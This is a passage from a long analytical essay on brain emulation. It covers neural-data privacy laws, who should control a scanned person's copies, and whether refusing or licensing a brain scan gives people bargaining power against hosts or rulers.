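Legislators chose the wording in response to headbands that read the brain's electrical signals, which had gone on sale to the public while medical privacy rules applied mainly in hospitals and clinics. The law firm Perseus Strategies (2024) called California's wording "the scientific and medical definition", and added that only neurotechnologies can gather such data. If Ann had worn a headband or had electrodes in her brain while she was alive, those recordings would count. A law that covered only the recordings could make Ann's copies worse without preventing anyone from making them.

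Colorado acted a few months earlier, and its law comes closer. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) defines neural data as information from "the measurement of the activity of an individual's central or peripheral nervous systems", if a device can help to process it. The act places neural data inside a wider category, biological data, which includes the analysis of a person's "neural properties, compositions, or activities". A map of Ann's synapses is surely an analysis of neural composition. But biological data must also be "used or intended to be used" for identification, and a company that wants Ann's copies to inspect cargo can say that it has no interest in identifying anybody. Her husband's lawyer could answer that the legislature found that neural data contains distinctive information about the structure of individual brains, though courts usually give a definition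 more weight than a preamble.

Other states have since followed. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* lists Montana, whose law covers "neurotechnology data", and Connecticut, whose definition concerns activity in the central nervous system. According to the essay, there is no comparable federal law.

Even a law that covered structural scans would have to give somebody the power to use it. Tech Policy Press' *Neural Data and Consumer Privacy* explains that Californians can ask what data a business holds about them, tell it not to sell the data and request deletion. SB 44, a Californian bill of 2025, would also make companies use neural data only for the purpose for which they collected it and delete it once they had achieved that purpose, according to the California State Senate's summary. This is a strong rule for an ordinary headset, but a host that collected a scan in order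 to run copies could say that its purpose will never be finished. These rights also belong to consumers, whom the statutes define as residents of the state, and it would be hard to argue that Ann is still a resident ten years after her death.

HIPAA is the exception, because its rules protect a patient's health information for fifty years after death and let the representative of her estate exercise her rights. If a hospital had scanned Ann's brain, her husband might be able to inspect the records and contest an unauthorised disclosure. But the rules apply only to health-care providers that bill electronically, insurers, and firms that handle records for them, so they probably don't cover the firm that preserved Ann or the company in Texas.

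### Chile and Europe

Chile has gone furthest in explicitly protecting the brain. In October 2021 it amended its constitution to require that the law especially protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the change, then bought a headset that reads the brain's electrical signals through the scalp, made by the American company Emotiv. He complained that Emotiv kept his recordings on its servers and that he could not access them without paying for a licence. Emotiv answered that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi. It reasoned that consenting to use the device was not express consent to research, and it ordered Emotiv to delete his data.

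Deletion is a stronger remedy than any Moore could have won, and it is what Ann's husband would most want. It is unclear whether he could get it in Chile. The constitution refers to information that comes from brain activity, and her scan would record structure. He might argue that experience shapes synapses, so a map of them records a lifetime of brain activity. A sympathetic court could accept that, though it would go well beyond the headset recordings in Girardi's case. Girardi was also alive and sued over his own recordings, so the ruling leaves open whether a widower could sue over his wife's scan.

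The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which includes a structural brain scan, and it gives extra protection to data about health. A living European could demand access to her scan and, in many circumstances, its erasure. But the regulation does not apply to the data of the dead, for which member states may make their own rules.

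Denmark extends data protection for ten years after death. If Ann had died in Copenhagen, a company would no longer be bound by the rule once those ten years had passed. France instead lets people leave instructions about what should happen to their data, which is closer to a right over one's own scan because Ann herself would decide. Both rules apply to data in general, and legislators probably had email accounts and social media profiles in mind. It is also unclear whether a European regulator could make a company in Texas obey them.

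Her husband may have one other legal ground in Europe, because he is alive and a scan containing Ann's memories would contain a great deal about him. Once a copy of Ann described their marriage to her host, the host would hold his personal data as well as hers. He would then have a claim over what the copy disclosed, though probably not over the customs work.

### UNESCO and the case against property

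In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. UNESCO's brochure on the text describes neural data as revealing "the structure, activity and function of the nervous system". The word "structure" covers the kind of scan that the American definitions leave out. According to the brochure, states should require an explicit opt-in, or some other legal basis, before anyone collects, processes, modifies or shares such data, except in life-threatening emergencies. They should also prevent the use of neurotechnology for social control or to enforce political conformity. This last provision is closer to the danger Shulman describes than anything in the American statutes, but the drafters had in mind the surveillance of living minds. The brochure's policies are for living patients,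 consumers, workers and children.

The Recommendation does not bind anyone. In Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, the law firm Covington suggests it could still become a starting point for binding laws, and notes that the European Union's AI Act drew partly on an earlier UNESCO text. The phrase "or some other legal basis" would let a government follow the Recommendation and still pass a statute authorising itself to scan people.

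The Stanford essay argues that property is the wrong model for these laws. American privacy law often treats data as something a person can exchange once a company has disclosed its terms. But people who wear a headset cannot judge what software will infer from their signals, so their consent means little. And if neural data is an asset, employers and insurers may come to expect it as a condition of a job or a policy. The essay would instead base the law on mental privacy and freedom of thought. It recommends that legislatures protect the inferences as well as the signals, restrict employers from demanding neural data, and let people challenge what a system concludes about them. It concedes that such abstract human rights do little until domestic law implements them, and it does not rule out property concepts altogether.

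The worry about employers seems stronger for scans than for headsets, because a scan could replace the employee. But Ann's case shows two advantages of property rights. They bind strangers, so if Moore had won on conversion, he could have pursued Sandoz directly. A duty that depends on a relationship doesn't bind anyone who receives the material later. Property rights also pass to heirs, while rights based on a person's privacy or feelings often end when she dies.

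Laws other than property law can provide both advantages. In 1971 Germany's Constitutional Court held that the state's duty to protect human dignity does not end at death. In a case brought by the adopted son of the late actor Gustaf Gründgens, it let stand a ban on a novel that caricatured him. A statute could likewise impose duties on everyone who holds Ann's scan, including those who never dealt with her, and let someone enforce them after her death. Under present law that person could not be one of her copies, since no court recognises an emulation as a person who can sue.

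## Whether the right belongs to the person scanned or to the copies

Even if a legislature closes these gaps, gives Ann all eight powers and binds everyone who ever holds her file, the scanning may kill her. In that case, someone else must hold those powers by the time the first copy runs.

By convention, the right would pass to Ann's estate when she dies. Her husband would decide first and his heirs after him, so in sixty years a great-nephew who never met her might be licensing her copies to the police. The right could instead pass to a copy. Unlike the great-nephew, a copy remembers what Ann agreed to and why, but the company can run a thousand copies that all remember it.

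The copy may also be unable to decide anything. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg warns that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to look after. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports a talk in which he said that an emulation might have rights but be unable to express its wishes. Someone else would then have to act for it.

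### Whether Ann survives the scan

Who inherits the right depends partly on whether a copy of Ann is Ann, and two of the three main views Chalmers sets out give different answers. On a psychological view, a person survives if her memories and other mental states carry on in the right way. If this is correct and the company runs a single copy, Ann has changed bodies and still holds her right, so no one inherits it. On a biological view, she survives only if her brain or body does. If that is correct, Ann is dead and the copy is a new person with no better claim than an identical twin, so the right passes under her will.

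On a closest-continuer view, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. That would be Ann herself if the scanner left her alive, and the copy if it did not. If Ann died and the company started two copies at the same moment, neither would be closer than the other, and on the usual version of the view a tie means that nobody continues her. A law based on this view would let the company end Ann's right by running a second copy.

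Philosophers disagree about personal identity. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 of them, in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17 per cent a biological one. The survey had no question about uploading, but it had one about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person out of new matter, which 38 per cent regarded as survival and 31 per cent as death. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate before trying it.

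He is more confident that a person would survive a slower procedure. If surgeons replaced one per cent of a brain each month with circuits that worked identically, he finds it very plausible that the same person would be there after 100 months. If a statute passed the right to Ann's estate after a scan but let her keep it after gradual replacement, its drafters would have to justify the difference, since both procedures could end with the same emulation.

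A court could not decide whether a copy is the person scanned by asking the copy. One practitioner told McKenzie and colleagues that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving as a copy would, by definition, keep expressing enthusiasm. A thousand copies of Ann would all sincerely testify that they were her if she had expected to survive scanning, but they might sincerely deny it if she had believed that scanning was death.

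When there are many copies, the most useful account comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Kent (2019) quotes at length in *Replication Ethics*. Parfit imagined surgeons dividing a brain and transplanting each half, so that two people wake up with one person's memories. They cannot both be the original, because they are different people. Parfit concluded that neither is the original, but that the original person should regard division as "about as good as ordinary survival", since her relation to each contains what matters in surviving. On this view, none of Ann's copies is the true heir, and each has as good a claim as it would have had if it were the only copy. The neuroscientist Michael Cerullo and others have defended a related view, branching identity, on which one person can continue along several branches.

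McKenzie and colleagues also record a version of the attitude that Shulman's host would select for, the view that deleting a branch may sometimes be permissible if its memories persist. They attribute it to Hayworth, the adviser who had urged caution on Eon and who argued in *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010) that preserving a brain and later uploading it is a cure for death. The view on deletion would comfort many people who want to be uploaded. It would also suit a company that wanted to delete a copy for refusing to do its work, since the company could save the copy's memories first and say that nobody had died.

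The same disagreement affects whether Ann's consent covers her copies. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, points out that whoever builds an emulation puts someone in a dangerous situation that they could not accept or refuse beforehand. He adds in a note that this would be easier to deal with if emulation preserved identity, because people could then arrange their own protection before the scan. If the copies are new people, Ann is consenting on behalf of a thousand people other than herself.

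A legislature can name the holder of the right without waiting for philosophers to agree, just as it names the relatives who may donate a body. It can choose whichever arrangement does most to prevent power from becoming concentrated.

### If Ann controls every copy

Giving the right to the person scanned is most plausible when that person survives the scan. Suppose Ann does, and a company now runs a thousand copies of her. If she holds all eight powers over them, she can assign a thousand people to their jobs by licensing each use, keep their wages as payment, and perhaps switch them off by withdrawing permission.

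This matters less if the copies aren't conscious. Chalmers argues that they probably would be. If surgeons replaced Ann's neurons one by one with circuits that behaved identically, her behaviour would never change. Her consciousness would have to vanish with a single neuron, fade while she sincerely insisted that nothing was different, or stay. He finds the first two hard to believe. People who think consciousness is essentially biological reject the conclusion, and no instrument can settle the dispute. In Live Science, Sandberg advises assuming that emulations feel and deserve rights, even if we doubt it.

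Ann might treat her copies badly even though they began as her. In *New in Draft*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, who loves science, hates housework and makes a duplicate to do the housework. The duplicate hates housework too, and is miserable. Schwitzgebel thinks the duplicate should have similar rights to the original, and probably half the original's money.

Ann's control would also be a political problem. A thousand trained inspectors who must obey one woman are a small version of the force that Shulman describes, and the law would have given her that force. The danger is greater if the source person is already powerful. A president who wants an army of his own copies needs only his own permission, so the scan right does not restrain him, and a rule that source people command their copies would make the army legally his. The copies might well disobey him, since each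 would remember being president, but the rule would give them no right to do so.

However, a large part of the right's appeal was the power to recall the copies. Ann was supposed to be able to end a licence if a new government took over the company. *Uploading Brain into Computer* asks whether a volunteer could still recall the emulation once it is living as a separate individual. It compares this to the Human Genome Project, whose donors could not remove their DNA from the public database, and describes a possible future case in which a volunteer regrets being uploaded but ethical rules forbid anyone to turn the emulation off.

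The law could define withdrawal more narrowly so that no copy would die. If Ann withdrew, the company would have to stop employing the copies and let each one move to another host. The new government would lose its inspectors. But somebody would have to pay for the computers, and Ann would no longer control all the copies, because they would have a say in where they went.

### If each copy controls the whole lineage

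A legislature persuaded by the idea of branching identity might instead treat every copy as Ann's full successor. Each of the thousand would hold the entire right over the lineage, meaning the original scan and all the copies descended from it. No single person would control the rest, but the company would need only one copy's consent to release the file. If each copy independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If each had a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would be more than 99.99 per cent.

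Real copies would share Ann's stubbornness, so they would be more likely to all refuse than if each decided independently. But the company chooses when and how to ask. It can start a fresh copy, make an offer, delete the copy if it refuses, and try a better offer on the next, as Shulman's host does when testing for loyalty. It can also ask a copy that has heard only the company's side for six months. If one copy agreed, that would release Ann's mind to every host named in the licence, whatever the other 999 thought.

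If any copy can grant licences and also withdraw permission for the whole lineage, one unhappy copy could cancel every licence the others signed. The power to license and the power to withdraw cannot both be absolute, so a court would have to decide which copy's decision counted.

### If Ann controls the scan and each copy controls itself

It seems more promising to treat the stored file separately from the copies that are running. The case for letting copies control themselves comes mainly from Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*. In a passage that Chomanski quotes, he observes that anyone with access to the computer can erase or change an emulation, or copy it without its noticing. He proposes strict privacy protection for emulations, and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, because it is "in a sense their physical bodies". Encryption and tamper-resistant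 machines might help enforce this. Gizmodo's list of rights for emulations includes a right not to be shut down against one's will and a right to copy or not copy oneself.

This would protect running copies from Ann and Ann from their decisions about the scan, but files that concern both her and the copies would still be a problem.

| Decision | If it is Ann's alone | If it belongs to the copies |
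|---|---|---|
| Restart the original scan | She creates people who cannot agree beforehand | They multiply her mind without asking her |
| Delete the original scan | Her copies may lose their backup | She cannot get rid of a file that thieves might want |
| Copy a state saved from a running copy | She can duplicate somebody against its will | One willing copy gives the company all it needs |

Deleting a backup would be a serious matter for an emulation. Sandberg describes a "partial death", in which an emulation is destroyed and then restored from a backup, losing only its memories since the last save. Without the backup, it would simply die. He also asks whether inactive backups should receive a share of the original person's property, in which case Ann would be deleting an heir.

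Saved states are the most dangerous of the three. A copy that has run for a minute contains almost everything in the scan. If it may authorise copies of itself, the company can ignore Ann and look for one willing copy, as it could if each copy controlled the whole lineage. Copying a copy would probably be ordinary practice. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Whole brain emulation*, a set of notes on economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, describes emulations that apply for jobs and create a copy to fill each one they get. The notes add that in some unregulated worlds emulations might have no veto, and Hanson and fellow economist Bryan Caplan have argued over how likely emulations are to be slaves.

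The best fix is to require two signatures for every new copy, one from the copy whose saved state the company wants to use and one from Ann. Neither could then release her mind without the other, and no one could duplicate a copy against its will. If the scanning had killed Ann, a trustee whom the company could neither appoint nor dismiss would have to sign in her place. Because the original scan has never been run, it cannot sign, and Ann's or the trustee's signature would have to be enough.

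The trustee would also need to know what earlier copies had said. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. Suppose one of Ann's copies spends a year in an interrogation unit and asks that nobody ever start it again. The company could obey the ban to the letter and still load a state saved the day before the copy objected. A ban on loading any earlier state would include the original scan, which the other 999 copies may need as a backup. A trustee who had a record of the objection could keep the scan but refuse to license it for interrogation.

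### Whether another copy is a benefit

Whoever authorizes new copies will probably be told that copying is a kindness, since each copy gets a life it would not otherwise have had. In a relevant thought experiment, Kent imagines Alice, Bob and others, all 21 and terminally ill. Scientists can scan their brains before they die, then either run Alice's life many times or run one life for each of many different people. Every emulation lives in a rich simulated world inside a sealed computer and affects nobody outside. If each life has the same value, a thousand Alices are worth as much as a thousand different people, and they cost less because they need only one scan.

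Kent doubts this arithmetic. He suggests that repeating Alice's life may add nothing, which he calls replication futility, or may add less than a different person's life would (replication inferiority). He finds it hard to escape the intuition that a billion identical Alices are less good than a billion different people, and thinks it could also be unjust to give Alice many lives and everybody else none. He extends both ideas to almost identical lives, since briefly changing a shade of colour cannot make much difference to a life's value.

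If Kent's intuition is correct, a trustee could reasonably tell a company that wants a thousandth copy of Ann to scan Bea instead, which would also keep the company from relying on a single template. The argument would be dangerous if anyone applied it to copies that already exist, because the company could reply that if the thousandth copy added nothing, deleting it would lose nothing. Kent, however, is asking which lives to create. His Alices are also identical and sealed off from the world, whereas Ann's copies begin to differ on their first day at work. He urges caution about measuring how similar existing people are, since such arguments could become a coded way of dehumanising disliked groups.

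### Joint consent and majority vote

Some files belong equally to many copies, such as a saved state from which five hundred of them started. One rule would be that nobody may use such a file unless all the copies agree. This is a strong defence against a company looking for one copy it can persuade, and starting extra copies would not help, because the company would still need the agreement of the old ones. It could try to get rid of the old ones instead. If paused copies don't count, the company can pause every copy that objects, but if they do count, a single forgotten paused copy can block every decision about the file for ever.

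*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, lists reasons why digital minds may be hard to count. The same program may run in several places at once, minds may merge or lose memories, and some may wake only occasionally. A rule that requires every copy to agree needs a reliable list of copies, and the company would be in the best position to falsify that list.

Unanimity also works badly for withdrawal. If all thousand copies must agree to end a licence, the company needs to keep only one of them loyal. A better rule would require every copy's agreement to release a shared file but let any one copy stop its further use. Copies already running could carry on, so a single objector could not end anyone's life. It could still stop a business that the other 999 wanted to expand, and it might demand a high price for its consent, like the landowners who hold out in Calabresi and Melamed's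 park example.

A majority vote would remove that problem but create a worse one, because the company could add voters by starting more copies. Suppose 400 of Ann's copies want to release the file and 600 do not. The company can start 201 more copies of one supporter and win by 601 votes to 600. Sandberg raises the same worry about public elections and calls it "ballot box stuffing". *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* observes that software is quick and easy to reproduce exactly if the hardware is available. If the law let only the copies running on a certain date vote, the company would start its extra supporters the day before. Requiring two signatures for each new copy would make this harder, provided the trustee realized that the company wanted 201 more inspectors in order to win the vote.

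*Ideas wanted*, a post in which Oxford researchers invited readers of the forum LessWrong to discuss democracy among emulations, begins from the principle of one person, one vote. One solution for public elections is to give each lineage a single vote, however many copies it contains, but the copies would still have to agree on how to cast it. A commenter on the post argues that licensing copies cannot work, because it will lead to either a huge majority of unlicensed copies without rights or an underworld that the state brutally represses. But a law could punish the host that made an unlicensed copy and leave the copy its rights. It would then also have to stop hosts from using unlicensed copies to win votes.

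No voting rule can make a thousand copies of Ann as independent as a thousand strangers, because the copies share her weaknesses. Their signatures become a more valuable check as their lives diverge, which gives the company another reason to prefer fresh copies.

### Copies that depend on their host

Giving the right to the copies would solve at least one problem, which is that Ann cannot see inside the data centre. Her copies work there and know what the company asks them to do. It is less clear that they could safely object. Under the definition Chomanski uses, one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, she can get it only from him, and he can withhold it as he pleases. Ann's copies would be vulnerable to the company in this sense as long as it was their only source of processor time.

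By this definition, the copies would also be less vulnerable if they had more suppliers, or if there were rules about when a supplier may cut them off. Chomanski doubts that Sandberg's legal protections would be enough, because the people enforcing them would be as selfish and ignorant as the people running the emulations. He would rather let emulations buy security from competing agencies, or choose their own citizenship, so that protecting them became profitable. Agencies could then gain customers by finding mistreated emulations.

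The proposal assumes that emulations have money to spend and can leave. If Shulman is correct that competition would push wages towards the cost of running a copy, emulations would have little left over for protection. They could leave only if their host handed over the file and kept no duplicate. A company that chose its template for obedience would have copies that didn't want to leave.

For the same reason, it would be risky to give copies every right that citizens have. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* favours considering rights for digital people to own property, make contracts and sue, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. If a host had picked the template, the host would hold much of that power. Ann's thousand copies could each buy shares, sign their half of the permission for the next copy and vote for the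 government the company preferred.

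## Whether refusing or charging for a scan gives people bargaining power

However the law divides the right between Ann and her copies, a host will bargain with them only if it would lose something by going elsewhere. The third premise is that it would, because without Ann's scan it must accept a worse template, pay more or wait longer. How much it would lose depends mostly on who else would let it use their scans.

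### The lawyer who agrees to copying

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines a contract lawyer who already exists as an emulation. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start from nothing. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her, so she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above her minimum, a lender can even advance the price of the copy's computer, and the copy can repay the loan and still be glad to exist.

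Each copy adds a lawyer to the market, so wages fall a little. The same reasoning leads her to keep accepting copies until wages reach the lowest income she would take. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, a large share of them are her copies, and many of the others have lost their work. Some of them may have refused copying on principle or held out for a better price, but this did nothing for wages because her copies filled every job they declined. Hanson adds in a note that the result requires only that there be too many willing lawyers for them to conspire to keep wages high.

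Hanson expects lenders to speed up this selection by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they are the most likely to repay. Caplan disagrees with much of Hanson's later work, but he similarly predicted in a 2016 critique for Econlib that "we'll pre-select robot-like humans to emulate".

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave a formula for the wage in each type of job:

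wage = cost of the computer + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + the extra payoff needed to make two productive emulations compete

Suppose the computer costs $20,000 a year to rent and run, a host spends $50 million training a template and spreads that over a million copies, and two good candidates compete, each willing to take part for an extra $500 a copy. The wage is $20,000 + $50 + $500, or $20,550. A right to refuse could affect the $500, because that is what people must receive before they will take part. But two competing candidates are enough to set that amount, so a third who demands $50,000 doesn't change the wage.

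In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of the computer an emulation runs on, once hosts have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. On a $20,000 computer, that would still allow a wage of $80,000. In a passage from the book reproduced by Econlib, the low wages depend on the assumption that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and have not organised to avoid competing.

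### What the best inspector could charge

Suppose a copy of Ann does customs work worth $100,000 a year and a copy of Bea does work worth $98,000. Each copy costs $20,000 a year to run. Both women are willing to be copied, and several hosts want a template. A host that uses Bea for free gains $78,000 per copy, while one that uses Ann gains $80,000 minus her fee. Ann can therefore charge up to $2,000 a year per copy, and if she asks for more, every host will switch to Bea. On a million copies, Ann would earn up to $2 billion a year, while Bea and everyone whose copies are less productive than hers would earn nothing.

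The most Ann can charge is the difference in value between her work and Bea's, plus the lowest fee Bea would accept. If Bea wanted $500 a copy, Ann could charge $2,500. If Bea refused and the next willing person, Carl, did work worth $90,000, Ann could charge $10,000.

If Ann refuses, the hosts use Bea instead and lose $2,000 per copy, or 2 per cent of the output. So the third premise is true in this case, but the loss is small. The hosts would lose half the output only if everybody who could do work worth more than $50,000 refused. If 10,000 people can do such work and only one in a thousand agrees, the hosts still have about ten people to copy, some of whom may have agreed because they needed the money.

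The best inspector probably has a close runner-up. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 10,000 inspectors will on average be nearly four standard deviations above the mean, but only about a quarter of a standard deviation ahead of the second best. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argues that the best worker's lead over the median grows dramatically as jobs become harder. If the lead over the runner-up grows too, a brilliant cryptographer might have more bargaining power than Ann.

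Even the $2,000 might not last, because the example holds the value of customs work fixed. That value falls as hosts add copies, since the millionth inspector will open crates that are less suspicious than those the first one opens. If Bea's copies are free to use, hosts will add them until the last one produces only the $20,000 it costs to run. Ann is about 2 per cent more productive than Bea, so at that point her advantage is worth about $400 a copy.

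Most of the gain goes to somebody other than the people scanned. If hosts compete for customers, prices fall and the gain goes to whoever pays for customs inspections. A single host would keep the gain, and might also push Ann's fee below $2,000, since she would have nobody else to sell to.

### A ruler who needs one volunteer

A company wants the most productive inspector, but a ruler may care more about obedience, and he can always consent to being copied himself. *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007) includes a commercial example. James Hughes, a bioethicist, had attacked Hanson's 1994 essay and wanted governments to regulate the labour of emulations. Hanson replied with the case of John Smith, an emulation starting a business that needs 10,000 workers. A copy costs $1 a year to run, but the legal wage is $100. If Smith obeys the law, his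 workers cost $1 million a year. If he instead makes 10,000 copies of himself and ignores the law, they cost $10,000 a year, plus whatever he spends on hiding the computers, and they are unlikely to report him.

A scan right would not stop Smith or a president who copied himself. A president who didn't want to copy himself could look for one loyal volunteer. Even if the other 49,999,999 adults in the country refused, copies of that volunteer could police them all. Ann's refusal would keep her own copies from policing her neighbours, but it would not protect her or them from the volunteer's copies.

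The ruler would probably have to accept a less able template, but he would lose little. If the volunteer does 60 per cent as much police work as the best officer in the country, the ruler can run five copies of the volunteer in place of three of the officer. He can also train the volunteer. Hanson notes that if no emulation has learned some trade, hosts can copy one who is willing to learn it. Ten years of training at $100,000 a year costs $1 million, or a dollar per officer across a million copies.

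The volunteer might gain some influence over a ruler who depended on him, especially if the law let him withdraw permission. But a second loyal volunteer would limit that influence, just as Bea limits Ann's fee.

In 1994 Hanson saw no clear military implications in emulation beyond the speed of the change and its general risks. He treated copied soldiers as another case of cheaper labour, which he thought had little bearing on basic military questions such as the relative cost of attack and defence. This leaves out how copied soldiers would help a ruler against his own citizens. Hanson comes closer to this issue in *The Age of Em*, where he concludes that strong central rulers become more feasible, partly because leaders can think faster than their subjects and put short-lived copies in positions of trust.

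### How other people's data lowers the price of yours

One person's sale can also lower the price others get in markets for ordinary data, where nobody is replacing anybody. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, argue that when a user shares her data, she also reveals information about other people, who then have less reason to protect their own. Prices fall, and people share too much. Jones and Tonetti worried about the opposite problem, that firms share too little.

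Acemoglu and colleagues start with a platform that values information about each of two users at 1. The first user values her privacy at one-half, so she will sell her data. The second values hers more highly, perhaps at 10. If the two are almost identical in the respects that interest the platform, it can learn nearly everything about the second user from the first user's data. The second user then has almost no privacy left to protect, so she sells for close to zero. Her data in turn reveals the first user, who can then also charge only a tiny price. The platform gets both sets of data for almost nothing, and the second user's loss of privacy is far greater than the platform's gain.

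In the full model, a user's data is a noisy measurement of some trait, and the platform pays her for the information her data adds to what it has already learned from others. If the trait varies as much as the noise does and she values her privacy at *v*, she receives *v*/2 when she is the only seller. If *n* people with exactly the same trait all sell, each receives *v*/(*n*(*n* + 1)). Two sellers receive a sixth of *v* each, and a hundred sellers receive about one ten-thousandth of *v* each.

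Competition between platforms does not solve the problem. When Acemoglu and colleagues add a second platform to their model, they find cases in which the result is worse than under a monopoly, because users split up to keep other people's data from revealing information about them and lose the benefits of sharing one platform.

The model applies only loosely to two strangers, because Bea's scan would reveal little about Ann's private memories. It applies better to a couple, since a scan of Ann's husband would contain much of what she hoped to keep private by refusing. It applies best to Ann's own copies. Two copies made from the same state are almost identical, so if each could license that state separately, the price would drop to whatever the more compliant one accepted. Requiring Ann's signature as well would prevent this.

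### Bargaining together

If everyone who could do the work bargained as a group, the hosts could not use Bea's scan instead of Ann's. The fee could approach $80,000 a year per copy, the whole difference between what a copy of Ann produces and what it costs to run. At that fee, a million copies would bring in $80 billion a year, or $800 million for each member of a group of a hundred with equal shares.

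A member who broke ranks and offered her own scan for $60,000 a copy could take every host's business and earn $60 billion a year, 75 times her share. An ordinary strike can survive a few strike-breakers because each of them fills one job, but copies of one person's scan can fill a million.

The group could threaten to punish a defector by dropping its price to zero, so that she too would soon earn nothing. Whether this would deter her depends on how quickly the others noticed. Suppose they take a year and the interest rate is 5 per cent. A loyal member's share, paid now and every year afterwards, has a present value of 21 times one year's share. A defector who slightly undercuts the group gets almost the whole market for a year, which in a group of a hundred is worth nearly a hundred times one member's share. On these assumptions, staying loyal is more profitable only in groups of up to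 about 21 members. If the others noticed within a month, a group of about 240 could hold together. Secret licences and hidden copies would lower that limit.

The copies of one person have the same difficulty. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and he expects clans to take a fraction of their members' wages. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias objects that one dissenter is enough to destroy the clan's margin, because a copy that must choose between deletion and a lower wage will take the lower wage. "No contract magically enforces itself", the commenter adds. Someone replies that clans need such contracts to recover the fixed costs of training and marketing, and will go bankrupt without them. This explains why a clan would want an enforceable contract, but not who would enforce it against a copy facing deletion.

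The law could enforce collective licensing by requiring every host to license scans through one body, much as collecting societies license songs for many musicians, and by voiding any private deal. Hughes proposed similar laws for the copies, including one that would reserve at least 30 per cent of their processor time for their own enrichment. He pointed out that some employers already evade minimum wages by paying in cash, and that governments respond by strengthening the law rather than abandoning it. Hanson answered that the incentive to cheat grows with the gap between the legal price and the natural one. At an annual fee of $80,000 per copy, a host that hid 10,000 unlicensed copies would save $800 million a year.

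Acemoglu and colleagues propose something close to such a body for ordinary data. Users would give their data to a trusted mediator, which would remove everything that revealed information about people who had declined to sell and pass the rest to the platform. Refusing would protect a person completely. Sellers would also receive more, because the platform would have to compensate them for everything it learned about them, including what it could have worked out from other people's data. Total welfare would never be lower than in the unregulated market. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that the scheme works only if the mediator is fully reliable.

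A mediator for scans could, at least in principle, remove information about Ann from her husband's file, but it could not remove Bea's ability to do Ann's job. To keep the fee up, the mediator would need the power to set a price for everyone and to turn hosts away. A body that could grant or refuse the use of every scan in the country would be an obvious target for a ruler to capture.

### When a host would miss you

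Ann has more bargaining power while scans are rare and expensive. The $2,000 limit applies only if hosts can scan Bea for free. Suppose a scan costs $100 billion, not far below the rough figure for a first human map, and a host uses it for ten years on a million copies. Replacing Ann then adds $10,000 to the yearly cost of each copy, so she could charge up to $12,000 a year per copy. Once the price of a scan falls to $1 billion, replacing her adds only $100.

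She has this advantage only after the host has paid to scan her, because until then she is competing with everyone else who would agree to be scanned. She also has it only if she can still withdraw permission, so a host who plans ahead would try to get her to give up that right before paying for the scan.

Hanson's essay suggests that very few people would benefit from scarcity. If scanning is expensive compared with copying, or computers are already cheap, the first emulations would gain experience and a reputation before any others exist. Billions of copies of the first few dozen might then fill almost every kind of job. Many of the first might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of being revived, if permission to experiment on their brains were easier to get. These patients could not bargain, but a right to refuse scanning would still matter, because a law requiring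 their consent before death would deprive hosts of what may be their easiest source of early scans.

Some work also needs more than one kind of mind. Hanson expects a large clan of copies to do worse in trades that depend on creativity, because its members think alike, and better in trades such as contract law, where a standard worker can build a reputation. Even so, *The Age of Em* predicts that most wages will go to the 1,000 most productive clans, and in an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy Hanson said that most emulations would be copies of the best few hundred humans. If there are 1,000 clans, one living person in eight million would have a scan that hosts would pay much for.

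A thousand people who can each withdraw their scans are a much better check on power than one, since a host that relied on all of them would have to keep most of them content. But variety helps only if the work that keeps a ruler in power requires it. A weapons laboratory may well need different minds, but a riot squad probably doesn't. If the ruler's only worry is a weakness shared by all the copies, three or four templates might be enough.

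### Shares and a tax on copies

Hanson's remedy for people whose labour loses its value is owning assets rather than licensing scans. He expects wages to collapse while total wealth grows, so he advises people to own a little of everything, including mutual funds and property, and if possible to sell fractions of their future wages for shares before wages fall. In Ann's case, a million copies produce $80 billion a year more than they cost. If the hosts kept all of it and 50 million citizens owned the hosts equally, each citizen would receive $1,600 a year. With a scan right and no shares, Ann would receive $2 billion and the other citizens nothing.

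Hanson recognises that people may fail to diversify and later demand that politicians fix the mistake. If politicians have to act, he would rather they taxed emulations and copies than banned them, and gave the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose. A tax of $10,000 a copy would raise $10 billion, or $200 for each citizen. Hosts would still run the copies, because each would cost $30,000 and produce $100,000. The tax would apply equally to copies of Ann, Bea, a willing volunteer or John Smith, so a host could not avoid it by copying someone else, as it can avoid Ann's fee.

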